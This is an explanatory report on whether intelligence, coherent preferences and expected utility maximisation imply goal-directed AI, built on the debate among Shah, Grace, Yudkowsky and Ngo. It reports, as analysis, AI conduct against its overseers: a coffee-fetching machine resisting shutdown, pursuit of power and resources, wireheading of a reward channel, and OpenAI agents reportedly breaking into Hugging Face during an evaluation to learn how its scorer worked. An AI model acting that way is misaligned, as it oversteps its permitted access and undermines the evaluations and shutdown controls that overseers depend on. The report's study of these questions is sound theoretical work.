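# How intelligence, goal-directedness, coherence and expected utility maximisation are related in AI systems

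## What intelligence, coherence, expected utility and goal-directedness mean

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a chain of inference about what any very capable system must be like. Writers phrase it differently, but the steps usually run in this order:

1. An intelligent system will have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones would cost it things it values.
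2. A system with coherent preferences maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the best probability-weighted average result.
3. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
4. A system that pursues goals gathers resources and protects itself, since both help with almost any goal.

Grace (2021) reconstructs the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* and adds the step that makes the conclusion worrying: AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably beat people at it, which is a serious risk to the extent that their goals might differ from ours.

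A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), a map of disagreements among AI safety researchers, lists a claim similar to the first step as an open question. This claim, "convergent rationality" (a term credited to David Krueger), is that any system with enough capacity ends up as a rational agent that chooses actions by their consequences. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts the first two steps, at least as a claim about how a superintelligent system would look to people, but rejects the third. Grace thinks the third step may hold as a tendency even if it doesn't follow logically.

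One problem is that the terms change meaning between steps of the argument. "Intelligence" has at least two meanings in this literature and "expected utility maximiser" at least three, and a step that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

### A small example: the Two Coins Game

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates all the basic terms of its framework with a simple game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2). The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong, and then the next round begins.

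A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some moment, such as "guessed 1, saw one head, guessed 0, saw one head". A *policy* is a rule that gives the player's action after every possible history. "Always guess 1" is a policy. With fair coins it is the best one, because exactly one head comes up half the time. It earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 earns 25 cents. "Keep count, and change the guess if the coins look biased" is also a policy. If each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one head with probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when p is above two thirds.

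A policy also covers histories that never occur. Two players can make identical guesses all evening with fair coins and still have different policies, because only one of them would have switched if the coins had kept landing heads.

A *world state* is a snapshot of the world at one moment, without the history that led to it. Suppose one player guesses 1 and then 0, another guesses 0 and then 1, and one head comes up each time. Both finish with a dollar in hand and one head showing on the table, so their final world states are the same even though their histories differ.

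A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, which can be either world states or whole histories. A utility function over world states, such as the number of dollars in the player's pocket, has to give those two players the same score, but a utility function over histories can give them different scores. It can also depend on things unrelated to money. For example, it might assign 1 to every history in which the guesses alternate between 0 and 2, however the coins land, and 0 to all other histories.

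A *reward function* gives a number at each step. In this game, it gives one dollar after a right guess and zero after a wrong one. Engineers train a learning system to make its total reward over time large, or theorists assume that it does so. Adding up the rewards over a whole game gives a utility function over histories. Turning a utility function over histories into a reward function is harder. For example, a reward function that depends only on the latest round cannot single out the alternating guesser, because alternation involves two rounds.

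### Two senses of intelligence

Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for what the ten had in common. They found an individual dealing with an environment that it does not fully know, and some notion of success, which in their view already implies a goal. Their informal summary is: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version gives each agent a single score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

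Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in the set E

The terms are these:

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is just a policy that may include chance: a rule giving the probability of each action after each history. The definition puts no limit on what goes on inside, and Legg and Hutter mention that π could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far. The goal sits inside the environment, since whatever the environment rewards is what the agent has to achieve.
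- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap lets Legg and Hutter add up reward over an unlimited future without choosing a discount rate, which would have fixed an arbitrary planning horizon (about 20 steps for a rate of 0.95).
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
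- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore a weight that halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

For example, suppose the Two Coins Game pays 1/2 for a right guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, which keeps the total within the cap. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has V = 0.5, guessing at random has V = 1/3, and always guessing 0 has V = 0.25. If the shortest program for the game were 20 bits long (an invented figure), the game would add 0.5 × 2^(−20), or about one two-millionth, to the score of the player who always guesses 1, and the rest of that score would have to come from other environments.

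Breadth matters a lot on this scale. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude learner that only keeps statistics on which action brought the most reward after each observation, because Deep Blue gets almost no reward outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

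Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from Υ is therefore not straightforward. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, which they call the rational and intelligent thing to do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. If that criticism is right, the ranking of agents needs some other basis. The criticism would not affect the factor V, which matters most for the chain of inference.

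V measures expected reward, and Υ sums it over many environments, so luck has little effect. Knowledge counts only to the extent that it leads to reward. For example, a player might work out that the coins land heads nine times in ten but still guess 0 in every round. That player earns the same reward in this game as one who guesses 0 out of ignorance, so the game adds the same amount to Υ for both.

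Shah uses a weaker sense of intelligence, under which the first of these players is the more intelligent. In this sense, an intelligent agent might know how the world will evolve and how to intervene to bring about different outcomes, yet not act on that knowledge, because the part of the system that predicts the future has no influence on the part that selects actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but he argues that this is because of what people choose to build and doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

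Legg and Hutter noticed the same possibility and set it aside. They write that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Ignoring such agents is sensible for a scale that ranks machines. The argument is less convincing as a general claim because, as Shah suggests, someone who looked inside the system might find the accurate predictions it wasn't using.

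The argument from intelligence to pursuing goals depends heavily on which sense of "intelligent" is used. Under the Legg-Hutter measure, success at goals is part of what the word means, so the conclusion is close to true by definition. But a high Υ means only that a system collects reward when the environment supplies a reward signal, and the measure does not cover what the system would do without one. Under the weaker sense, the conclusion needs a separate argument. Shah adds that anyone who refuses to call the idle predictor intelligent has made goals part of the word's meaning, and can then ask whether people might build something equally useful that is not "intelligent" in that sense.

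### Coherence and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Coherence is a property of preferences. The standard account comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their proof in 1947. They consider an agent that compares *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Their four axioms are:

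- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never lacks a view.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

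The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Let A, B and C be leaving the Two Coins Game with two dollars, one dollar and nothing, and let the player's utilities for them be 1, 0.6 and 0. An even chance of A or C has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. B for certain has 0.6, so the player takes B. Both options pay one dollar on average, so utility need not be proportional to dollars (or reward). B's utility of 0.6 means that the player is indifferent between B and a 60 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a break-even probability exists.

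We can check independence with the same numbers. If a coin is tossed first and the player gets C on tails, the player compares an even chance of B or C, worth 0.3, with a one-in-four chance of A, worth 0.25. The player still prefers the option that contains B.

A second player with utilities 1, 0.4 and 0 ranks A above B above C just as the first player does, but would take the gamble. The two players differ only when they have gambles to choose between. Shah observes that when every action leads to one known outcome, the axioms require only a transitive ranking. The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying the first player's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, and B still beats the gamble, by 11 to 10.

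In this report, "coherent" means having preferences that satisfy these axioms. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the word the same way; it is a reference page from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay. The reason to expect a capable system to be coherent comes from separate arguments that an agent with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences (a *money pump*). The theorem describes only what follows if preferences obey the axioms. It does not establish that any given machine has preferences, and it does not specify whether the outcomes are world states or histories.

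"Preferences" is also ambiguous. It can mean the preferences an observer infers from a system's behaviour, or the preferences inside the system that produce the behaviour. Grace insists on the second meaning. She argues that a system can be incoherent even if a consistent set of preferences would explain its behaviour, because the preferences that drive it may conflict.

### Three things called an expected utility maximiser

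In the broadest usage, a system is an expected utility maximiser if it is *representable* as one, meaning that it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, whatever happens inside it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supports this sense, since it shows only that a suitable function exists. For example, a machine in the Two Coins Game that has no moving parts, just a label that reads "1", always guesses 1, and so behaves as if it were maximising expected dollars against fair coins. How much the description excludes depends on what the utility function may range over. If it may range over whole histories, the description excludes very little.

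An *explicit* expected utility maximiser stores a utility function and chooses actions by calculating its expectation. AI Impacts define maximising expected utility as a decision-making strategy in which an agent assigns a value to each outcome, assigns a probability to each outcome given each available action, and takes the action with the highest average value. In the Two Coins Game, such a program would hold a table of payoffs and an estimate of the coins' bias. It would calculate that the three guesses are worth 25, 50 and 25 cents on average, and choose the guess worth 50 cents. Against fair coins, once it had settled on its estimate, its guesses would be indistinguishable from those of the machine with the label. If the coins were replaced with ones that nearly always land heads, the program would move to guessing 2, while the machine's label would not change.

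Shah expects explicit maximisers to pursue goals most of the time, because a utility function that somebody has written into a system must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. That is an extra assumption about which utility functions end up in machines, and it does not follow from the fact that a system can be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

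The third usage refers to a *reward maximiser*, a system that maximises the sum of a reward signal over time. Shah separates this case because some well-known worries apply only to reward maximisers. One is *wireheading*, in which a system seizes control of its own reward channel. Suppose a device pays out the dollars in the Two Coins Game. A player who maximises the payout has reason to tamper with the device, but a player whose utility function counts correct guesses does not, because extra dollars don't add to the count. Both players are expected utility maximisers in the broad sense. Shah thinks AI systems need not be reward maximisers, though he concedes that he does not know how to build systems that reliably avoid the problem.

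The second step of the chain establishes at most the first usage. It does not show that a machine calculates expectations or that it will interfere with its reward channel.

### Goal-directedness and instrumental subgoals

Goal-directedness is the least precise of the four notions. Grace describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah considers an agent goal-directed if, for some goal, people can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

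His illustration compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, a method that searches through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other has a giant table that lists a move for every position. On the ordinary game they play identically. Then someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program reads the new rules and plays perfectly again, while the table keeps producing three in a row and loses to almost anyone. "It is trying to win" was a good guide to the first program's behaviour and a bad guide to the second's, even though nobody could have told them apart beforehand. (The label and the calculating program in the Two Coins Game differ in much the same way.)

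A reader of the essay suggested in a comment that the second program still involved a goal, in whatever process wrote the table. The reply was that it did, but that the goal need not be inside the AI system. Goal-directedness in this sense is therefore a property of a particular system and how it responds to change, so a designer with a goal can build a system that is not goal-directed.

Searching for the best action is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Shah notes that many people are goal-directed without having a goal written into the brain that they consult when they act. And an agent might search through all its options for one whose name starts with the letter A, which hardly counts as having a goal. Shah wants "human well-being" to qualify as a goal and "follow this exact policy" and "pick actions that start with A" not to, but he admits that he has no theory that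 distinguishes them. Without some such distinction the notion is useless, because "follow this exact policy" would make every system goal-directed. Researchers have since proposed formal measures, but most statements of the chain use the intuitive sense.

Shah also warns that people may say a system "pursues a goal" only because they don't understand how it works and have no better way to predict it than to ask what someone with that goal would do. Such predictions may be poor, and this way of making them may stop seeming natural once people learn how the system works. The chain depends on the stronger claim that predicting the system from its goal is accurate, including in situations nobody has tried.

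A *convergent instrumental subgoal* is something useful for many different final goals, such as money, computing power or continued operation. A machine that is trying to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is shut down. Some writers include the pursuit of such subgoals in the definition of goal-directedness. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* characterises goal-directed behaviour by generalisation to novel circumstances and the acquisition of power and resources. Shah treats acquiring power and resources as a consequence of goal-directedness, because power helps with a wide variety of goals and so does not reveal any particular one. His usage is better for testing the chain. If gathering resources is part of what "goal-directed" means, the fourth step is true by definition, and the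 third step has to establish everything the two were meant to establish together.

How convergent a subgoal is depends on which final goals are considered. In the Two Coins Game, a player saving for a book and a player saving for a meal both want dollars. A player whose utility function ranks histories only by whether the guesses alternate between 0 and 2 wants the game to continue but has no use for the money. The best-known source for the idea, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, does not consider players like this one. Omohundro, as Shah quotes him, calls a system an artificial intelligence only if "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". He then argues that such a system will want to be rational, will distil its goals into a utility function, and will protect that function from modification. His argument goes from goals to expected utility maximisation,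 the reverse of the third step of the chain.

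## The case that capable systems become coherent pursuers of outcomes

There are three main arguments that capable AI systems will become coherent and pursue outcomes. The argument from exploitation is that someone can use a series of trades to make a system with incoherent preferences lose things it values. The argument from selection is that training and evolution remove such systems, whether or not the systems register the loss. The argument from pressure, which has a weaker conclusion, is that incoherence gives a system or its builders a reason to change the system, and that these changes tend to make it more goal-directed. Each argument starts from a different assumption about the system.

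### Exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and would pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and a little money.

1. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry.
2. It pays a cent to swap the cherry for a banana.
3. It pays a cent to swap the banana for an apple.

The agent now has its apple back and is three cents poorer. If it started with a dollar, it could repeat the cycle 33 times and finish with one cent. It agreed to every trade, yet it is worse off by its own preferences. Those preferences violate the axiom of transitivity, and no utility function can represent them, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

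The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same pattern in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on why people should think about good decisions and advanced AI in terms of expected utility. His example is a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer pays a penny to replace a mushroom slice with pineapple, then accepts two free swaps, to onion and back to mushroom. So a cycle can cost an agent money even if the agent would pay for only one of the swaps. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* classes this as a dominated strategy because, however many pennies pizza is worth, the customer would have had the same pizza and an extra penny by keeping the original slice.

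An agent with circular preferences can lose money even without a cunning trader to exploit it. Arbital repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will spend a lot on taxis. The loss can matter even to an agent that doesn't value money for its own sake. AI Impacts also assumes that the agent prefers any fruit to nothing and that fruit is for sale, so every cent it loses could have bought it some fruit.

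A cycle over fruit involves no uncertainty, so it shows at most that an agent needs a consistent ranking. To reach *expected* utility, the argument must also show that agents that break the independence axiom can lose money needlessly. Suppose a player gets nothing if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the player gets either a dollar for certain or an even chance of two dollars, depending on a switch that starts on the certain dollar. Before the toss, the player prefers the gamble and pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, the player now prefers the certain dollar and pays another cent to move the switch back. If it lands tails, the first cent bought nothing. Either way, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

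This second pump is more open to dispute. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a 2019 post, objected that the loss is guaranteed only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Someone who thinks that moving the switch changes the odds is making a bet, and may be right. Another commenter answered that an exploiter can use sources of chance whose odds are well understood, such as coins that people have tossed many times. The first commenter granted this, but pointed out that it works neatly only if one part of the agent estimates probabilities and a separate part chooses, which need not be the case. He thought expected utility was better supported by theorems that derive an agent's probabilities from the requirement not to lose than by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given.

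All of these cases assume that the agent has preferences about what it ends up with. Omohundro's *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) describes exploitation as a system giving up resources without gaining anything it values. If an agent's preferences are about something other than what it ends up with, the same trades may be harmless. Grace imagines an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home, and boasts of having pumped them for money. The traveller isn't worried, because they wanted to visit Paris.

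Omohundro (2008) explicitly assumes systems that already have goals. The argument also assumes that these systems can redesign themselves, because it reaches utility functions by way of self-improvement. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can repair a cycle in its preferences before anyone exploits it. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" because he expects them to be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

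Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky's argument also starts from goals. One reviewer of Shah's essay took Yudkowsky to be claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for such agents. Shah replied that, whatever the original intention, readers come away thinking the theorems show that advanced AI will have goals. A second reviewer thought coherence arguments should include the claim that an agent won't give away unlimited money for nothing, which does imply some goal-direction. Shah answered that no theorem forbids giving money away like this. He might do it because he valued the recipient's happiness, or trusted them to do more good with the money than he could.

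### Selection

An agent that wants to trade in circles is a problem for the exploitation argument. If it values that history of trades, it loses nothing by its own standards. More generally, any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2026 comment under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that reinforcement learning would remove strategies that run in circles, because they would score worse in almost any environment that grades later outcomes. (Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.) He thinks the same is true of biological organisms, and that this is why they mostly behave in daily life as if their desires were ranked. He says reinforcement learning would also "crush out" strange preferences over histories.

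This version is stronger because the training score depends on what an agent ends up with, not on its reasons for acting. Suppose a training environment gives each agent a dollar, sells apples at ten cents, and scores the agent by how many apples it holds at the end. An agent that goes round the fruit cycle ten times loses 30 cents and can afford seven apples instead of ten. Another agent might go round ten times because it values histories full of circular trades. That agent is perfectly coherent and nobody can exploit it, but it also finishes with seven apples, so it gets the same low score and training changes it just as much.

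Yudkowsky's example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken in during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In Yudkowsky's view, agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. The incident fits his account, since the agents overcame unfamiliar obstacles to pursue an outcome. But it is weak evidence about coherence, because anyone who thinks that training on outcomes produces goal-directed systems would have expected something similar, whatever they thought of the axioms.

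The selection argument assumes only that training can change the system's behaviour and, more importantly, that the grader scores outcomes. One respondent's reply centred on this second assumption. He divided the case into two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that has to be supplied. The second is that if outcomes matter to it, a highly competent version will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. He agreed that training could supply the missing reason, and that developers already train systems this way, especially when an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) provides the score. He even called it a strong default expectation that future powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he objected that Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first claim without arguing for it. No theorem guarantees that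 claim, and he thought this gap might be important for making AI safe.

Much of the rest of that exchange was about terminology. Another commenter said that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide class of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's point about training. The respondent wanted to keep the name for claims about what follows once an agent cares about outcomes, and to treat what developers will do as a separate prediction. The distinction is worth keeping whatever the names, because a change in how companies train their models could make the prediction fail without affecting whether the mathematical argument is valid.

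The respondent also described a setting where the pressure seems to be absent. A class of teenagers runs a pretend stock market. None of them cares about making fake money, but they all enjoy making the prices show their favourite silly numbers, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. His opponent replied that those students would soon run out of money, and players who followed coherent procedures would then dominate the trading. That is a good answer if at least a few players want the money and running out of it prevents someone from trading, but otherwise the silly prices could last all term.

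Shah has moved somewhat towards the conclusion, though not because of coherence. When he wrote his essays, he doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) would lead to general AI. He later wrote that this was more likely than he had thought, and that the approach was likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", to produce strongly goal-directed systems.

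Even when the grader scores only outcomes, selection can remove a preference only if it lowers the score in the situations that training covers. In the apple example, training would not select against a preference for circular trades that appeared only after the final count, because it would not lower the agent's score.

### Pressure

Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. She argues that this matters less than people think, in four steps:

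1. A consideration doesn't have to rule out any behaviour in order to make some behaviours more likely than others.
2. Whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour.
3. A system that is incoherent on the inside is subject to incentives to change.
4. The changes will probably make it more goal-directed.

The incentives can work in three ways. The system may reform its own preferences, its designers (or a procedure that selects for success) may make it more coherent, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. The last two overlap with the selection argument. Grace focuses on self-reform and expects the others to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

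Her first example is Alex, a creature that twitches on the ground. An observer can always say that Alex wants exactly that series of twitches. But if Alex in fact has other preferences that conflict, and can notice and correct the conflict, then Alex will change, and so will its behaviour.

A more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which deals with a gym on its owner's behalf. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Then it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes, which is $1 more than the original price for nothing extra. Assistant-Bot might have wanted this exact sequence, or it might enjoy agreeing to things. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then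 its desire to save money gives it a reason to revise its policy. The owner and the manufacturer have a similar reason.

Grace supports the fourth step with hypotheses she calls initially plausible. A reformed system will probably resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. For instance, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to suddenly want to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different views will expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, so it moves less far in any direction than it would under one of them. If reform keeps the same concerns and removes waste, it should usually strengthen goal-directedness and rarely produce a creature like the twitching one. The resemblance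 matters because, in a world full of balls and without dolphins, a creature that coherently wanted to ride a dolphin might look *less* goal-directed than before.

Some odd preferences create no such internal pressure. Grace notes that a creature can coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, so it has no internal reason to change. But if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to alter the system.

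An agent that learns to waste less may also not end up with anything like a single utility function. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives the example of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds. This person may learn to make sensible large-scale plans that don't waste resources that could have brought more of either, and still not use one utility function in every context. If values are influences that particular situations activate, and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens, then a single function for all contexts would be an unnatural result of learning. A commenter on Grace's essay added that a creature that keeps falling for one particular money pump might adopt a simple fix for that pump, which would reduce the pressure to become coherent in general.

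AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before a system will make its own preferences coherent. The system has to be able to detect the incoherence, which may be hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The system has to respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more coherent, when it could instead conclude that losing money must be good because each trade was good. And it has to be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts adds that, as far as anyone knows, the pressure towards coherence may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

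### The replies to Grace

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that Grace had strengthened the wrong part of the argument. He thought it still lacked an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser. Grace relies on internal preferences that differ from behaviour, but she describes such a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. That is a description of behaviour, so in Ngo's view Shah's original criticism still applies.

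Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a class of games, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but nobody knows what a person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, replied that he would be delighted with a theorem showing that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that this would be useful for setting priorities. But he thought it would be harmful for designing an artificial liver, because health points don't describe cells or metabolism, and he thought people who design AI systems in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

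Grace didn't answer Ngo in that discussion, but her essay contains a partial reply. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple's conflict is a reason to expect their car to leave eventually. This makes it plausible that inner conflict exists separately from present behaviour. But the example doesn't show how to find the equivalent of the couple inside a neural network, which is what Ngo was asking for.

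Shah objected that Grace had mistaken his target. He had been arguing against the idea that principles of rationality show that a superintelligent agent must care about something. He thinks the argument from coherence works if an agent cares about things and those things are probably fairly simple, but that premise already assumes goal-directedness. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions from encoded knowledge) would not be well described as caring about things, and thought it questionable to describe GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that way.

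Grace replied by distinguishing between having goals weakly and having them strongly. An agent that acts on flickering urges towards different outcomes has goals weakly, and she expects it to become one that seeks some of those outcomes more systematically. She had always taken coherence arguments to apply only to that change, so Shah's essay had looked to her like an attack on it. Shah said she was basically right, although he didn't know how strong the effect was. They also agreed that there is probably no such pressure towards coherence on systems with no goals at all. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested that Shah avoid the misunderstanding with a title such as "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something".

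Shah and Grace agree that coherence may help turn a system's weak goals into strong ones, but that something else has to explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place. Shah called this earlier step, from intelligence to weak goals, "relatively weak" in the arguments then available. The selection argument is one attempt to explain it.

### Convergent rationality and growing capability

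David Krueger's "convergent rationality" is broader than any of these arguments because it covers every sufficiently capable system, even one that starts without goals. The arguments from exploitation and from the pressure Grace describes can't establish it on their own, since both assume a system that already cares about something. The argument from selection could come closer, but only for systems that somebody trains or selects on outcomes.

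*What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes a narrower claim, that coherence arguments and similar pressures "seem to roughly scale with capabilities". If so, systems far beyond human ability would come close to maximising expected utility, while systems at about the human level might be like people, who are fairly goal-directed but only partly satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Researchers might then have years to work on human-level systems that were less single-minded than the theory suggests. The post offers this tentatively, and warns that treating goal-directedness as closeness to the axioms could be wrong in many ways.

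In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a reason to expect AI systems to at least appear more coherent as they become more capable. He argues that if people could notice a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too. It would then fix the failure unless doing so was not worth the trouble, in which case people would not find anything they could exploit. The conditions that AI Impacts lists also suggest that coherence will increase with capability, since a more capable system should be better at detecting its own inconsistencies and may have more power to change itself. But greater capability does not by itself make the losses from inconsistency larger or make the system care about them.

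Humans are the main evidence that the pressure towards coherence can be weak. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, people are still incoherent on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the independence axiom. She doesn't think this settles much about machines. Computers have quickly managed things that took human evolution and culture that long, and the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is to become more coherent, which may be very different for software. Humans may also have faced pressure against coherence, because some hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

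Yudkowsky has also written that a cognitively powerful system might not be "sufficiently optimized" to look coherent, in which case the prediction of coherence would not apply to it. For example, someone might build a system by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself or creating successors.

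## The case that maximising some utility function implies no goals

Besides coherence, the arguments from exploitation, selection and pressure all require either an agent that already cares what it ends up with or a grader who scores outcomes. Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* explains why coherence is not enough. Every policy maximises some utility function, including policies that are not goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without having goals. Shah objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. Whether people are especially likely to build goal-directed systems is a separate question, which he discusses in another essay.

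### Every policy maximises some utility function

The proof takes any policy and builds a utility function from it. For a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The utility of an episode is the sum of U over its steps. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step in any environment, so its expected utility over T steps is T, the maximum possible. A system with a different policy gets less whenever it reaches a history after which the two policies differ, so its expected utility is lower if it has any chance of reaching one.

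Suppose a player in the Two Coins Game guesses 0 in odd rounds and 2 in even rounds, for ten rounds. The utility function built from this policy gives that player a score of 10. A player who always guesses 0 scores 5, and a player who always guesses 1 scores 0, despite winning about twice as much money as either of the others.

If a policy chooses partly at random, U must instead give 1 to every action the policy might take. The system then achieves the maximum utility, but so does any other system that chooses only from those actions.

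AI Impacts give a simpler version, in which the utility function rates the history that actually happened above every other history. Shah's version also fits what the system would have done after histories that never occurred. Neither version helps predict a system's behaviour, since you have to know the behaviour before you can write down the function. One commenter called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

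A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction noticed a flaw in Shah's version, which appears when an action can end the episode. Suppose the policy's first action ends it:

- A system that follows the policy earns 1, and the episode is over.
- A system that deviates once earns 0 at the first step, but the episode continues. If it then complies for two steps, it earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

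The policy therefore fails to maximise the function built from it. The function can be fixed by assigning zero to every step after the first deviation, so that the second system gets 0. This works in general. Until another policy first deviates from the original, it encounters the same histories with the same probabilities and gets the same utility. From the step where it deviates, it gets nothing, while the original policy gets 1 at that step, so the other policy's total stays lower. The fixed function is still a utility function over histories, because a history includes any earlier deviation.

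Shah replied that he had been assuming episodes that never end, where he thought either version would work. (Later steps then have to count for less, or the totals would be infinite.)

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem adds

Shah argues that a theorem about expected utility maximisers still has content even if everything maximises expected utility, because it is about choices under uncertainty. An agent that already has probabilities for the results of its actions and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes can use the theorem to choose between gambles.

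In a later comment he presents the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Recording which outcome a system picks from every pair of N possible outcomes takes N(N − 1)/2 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranking with N entries is enough, so ten outcomes need 10 entries instead of 45. Recording choices between lotteries is much harder, because there are infinitely many lotteries even with only two outcomes. But if the choices satisfy the axioms, N utilities, one for each outcome, are still enough to work out which of two lotteries the system will pick.

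The theorem does not restrict the values of the N numbers. People often reach stronger conclusions by adding a condition that is not part of the theorem, such as that utility rises with money.

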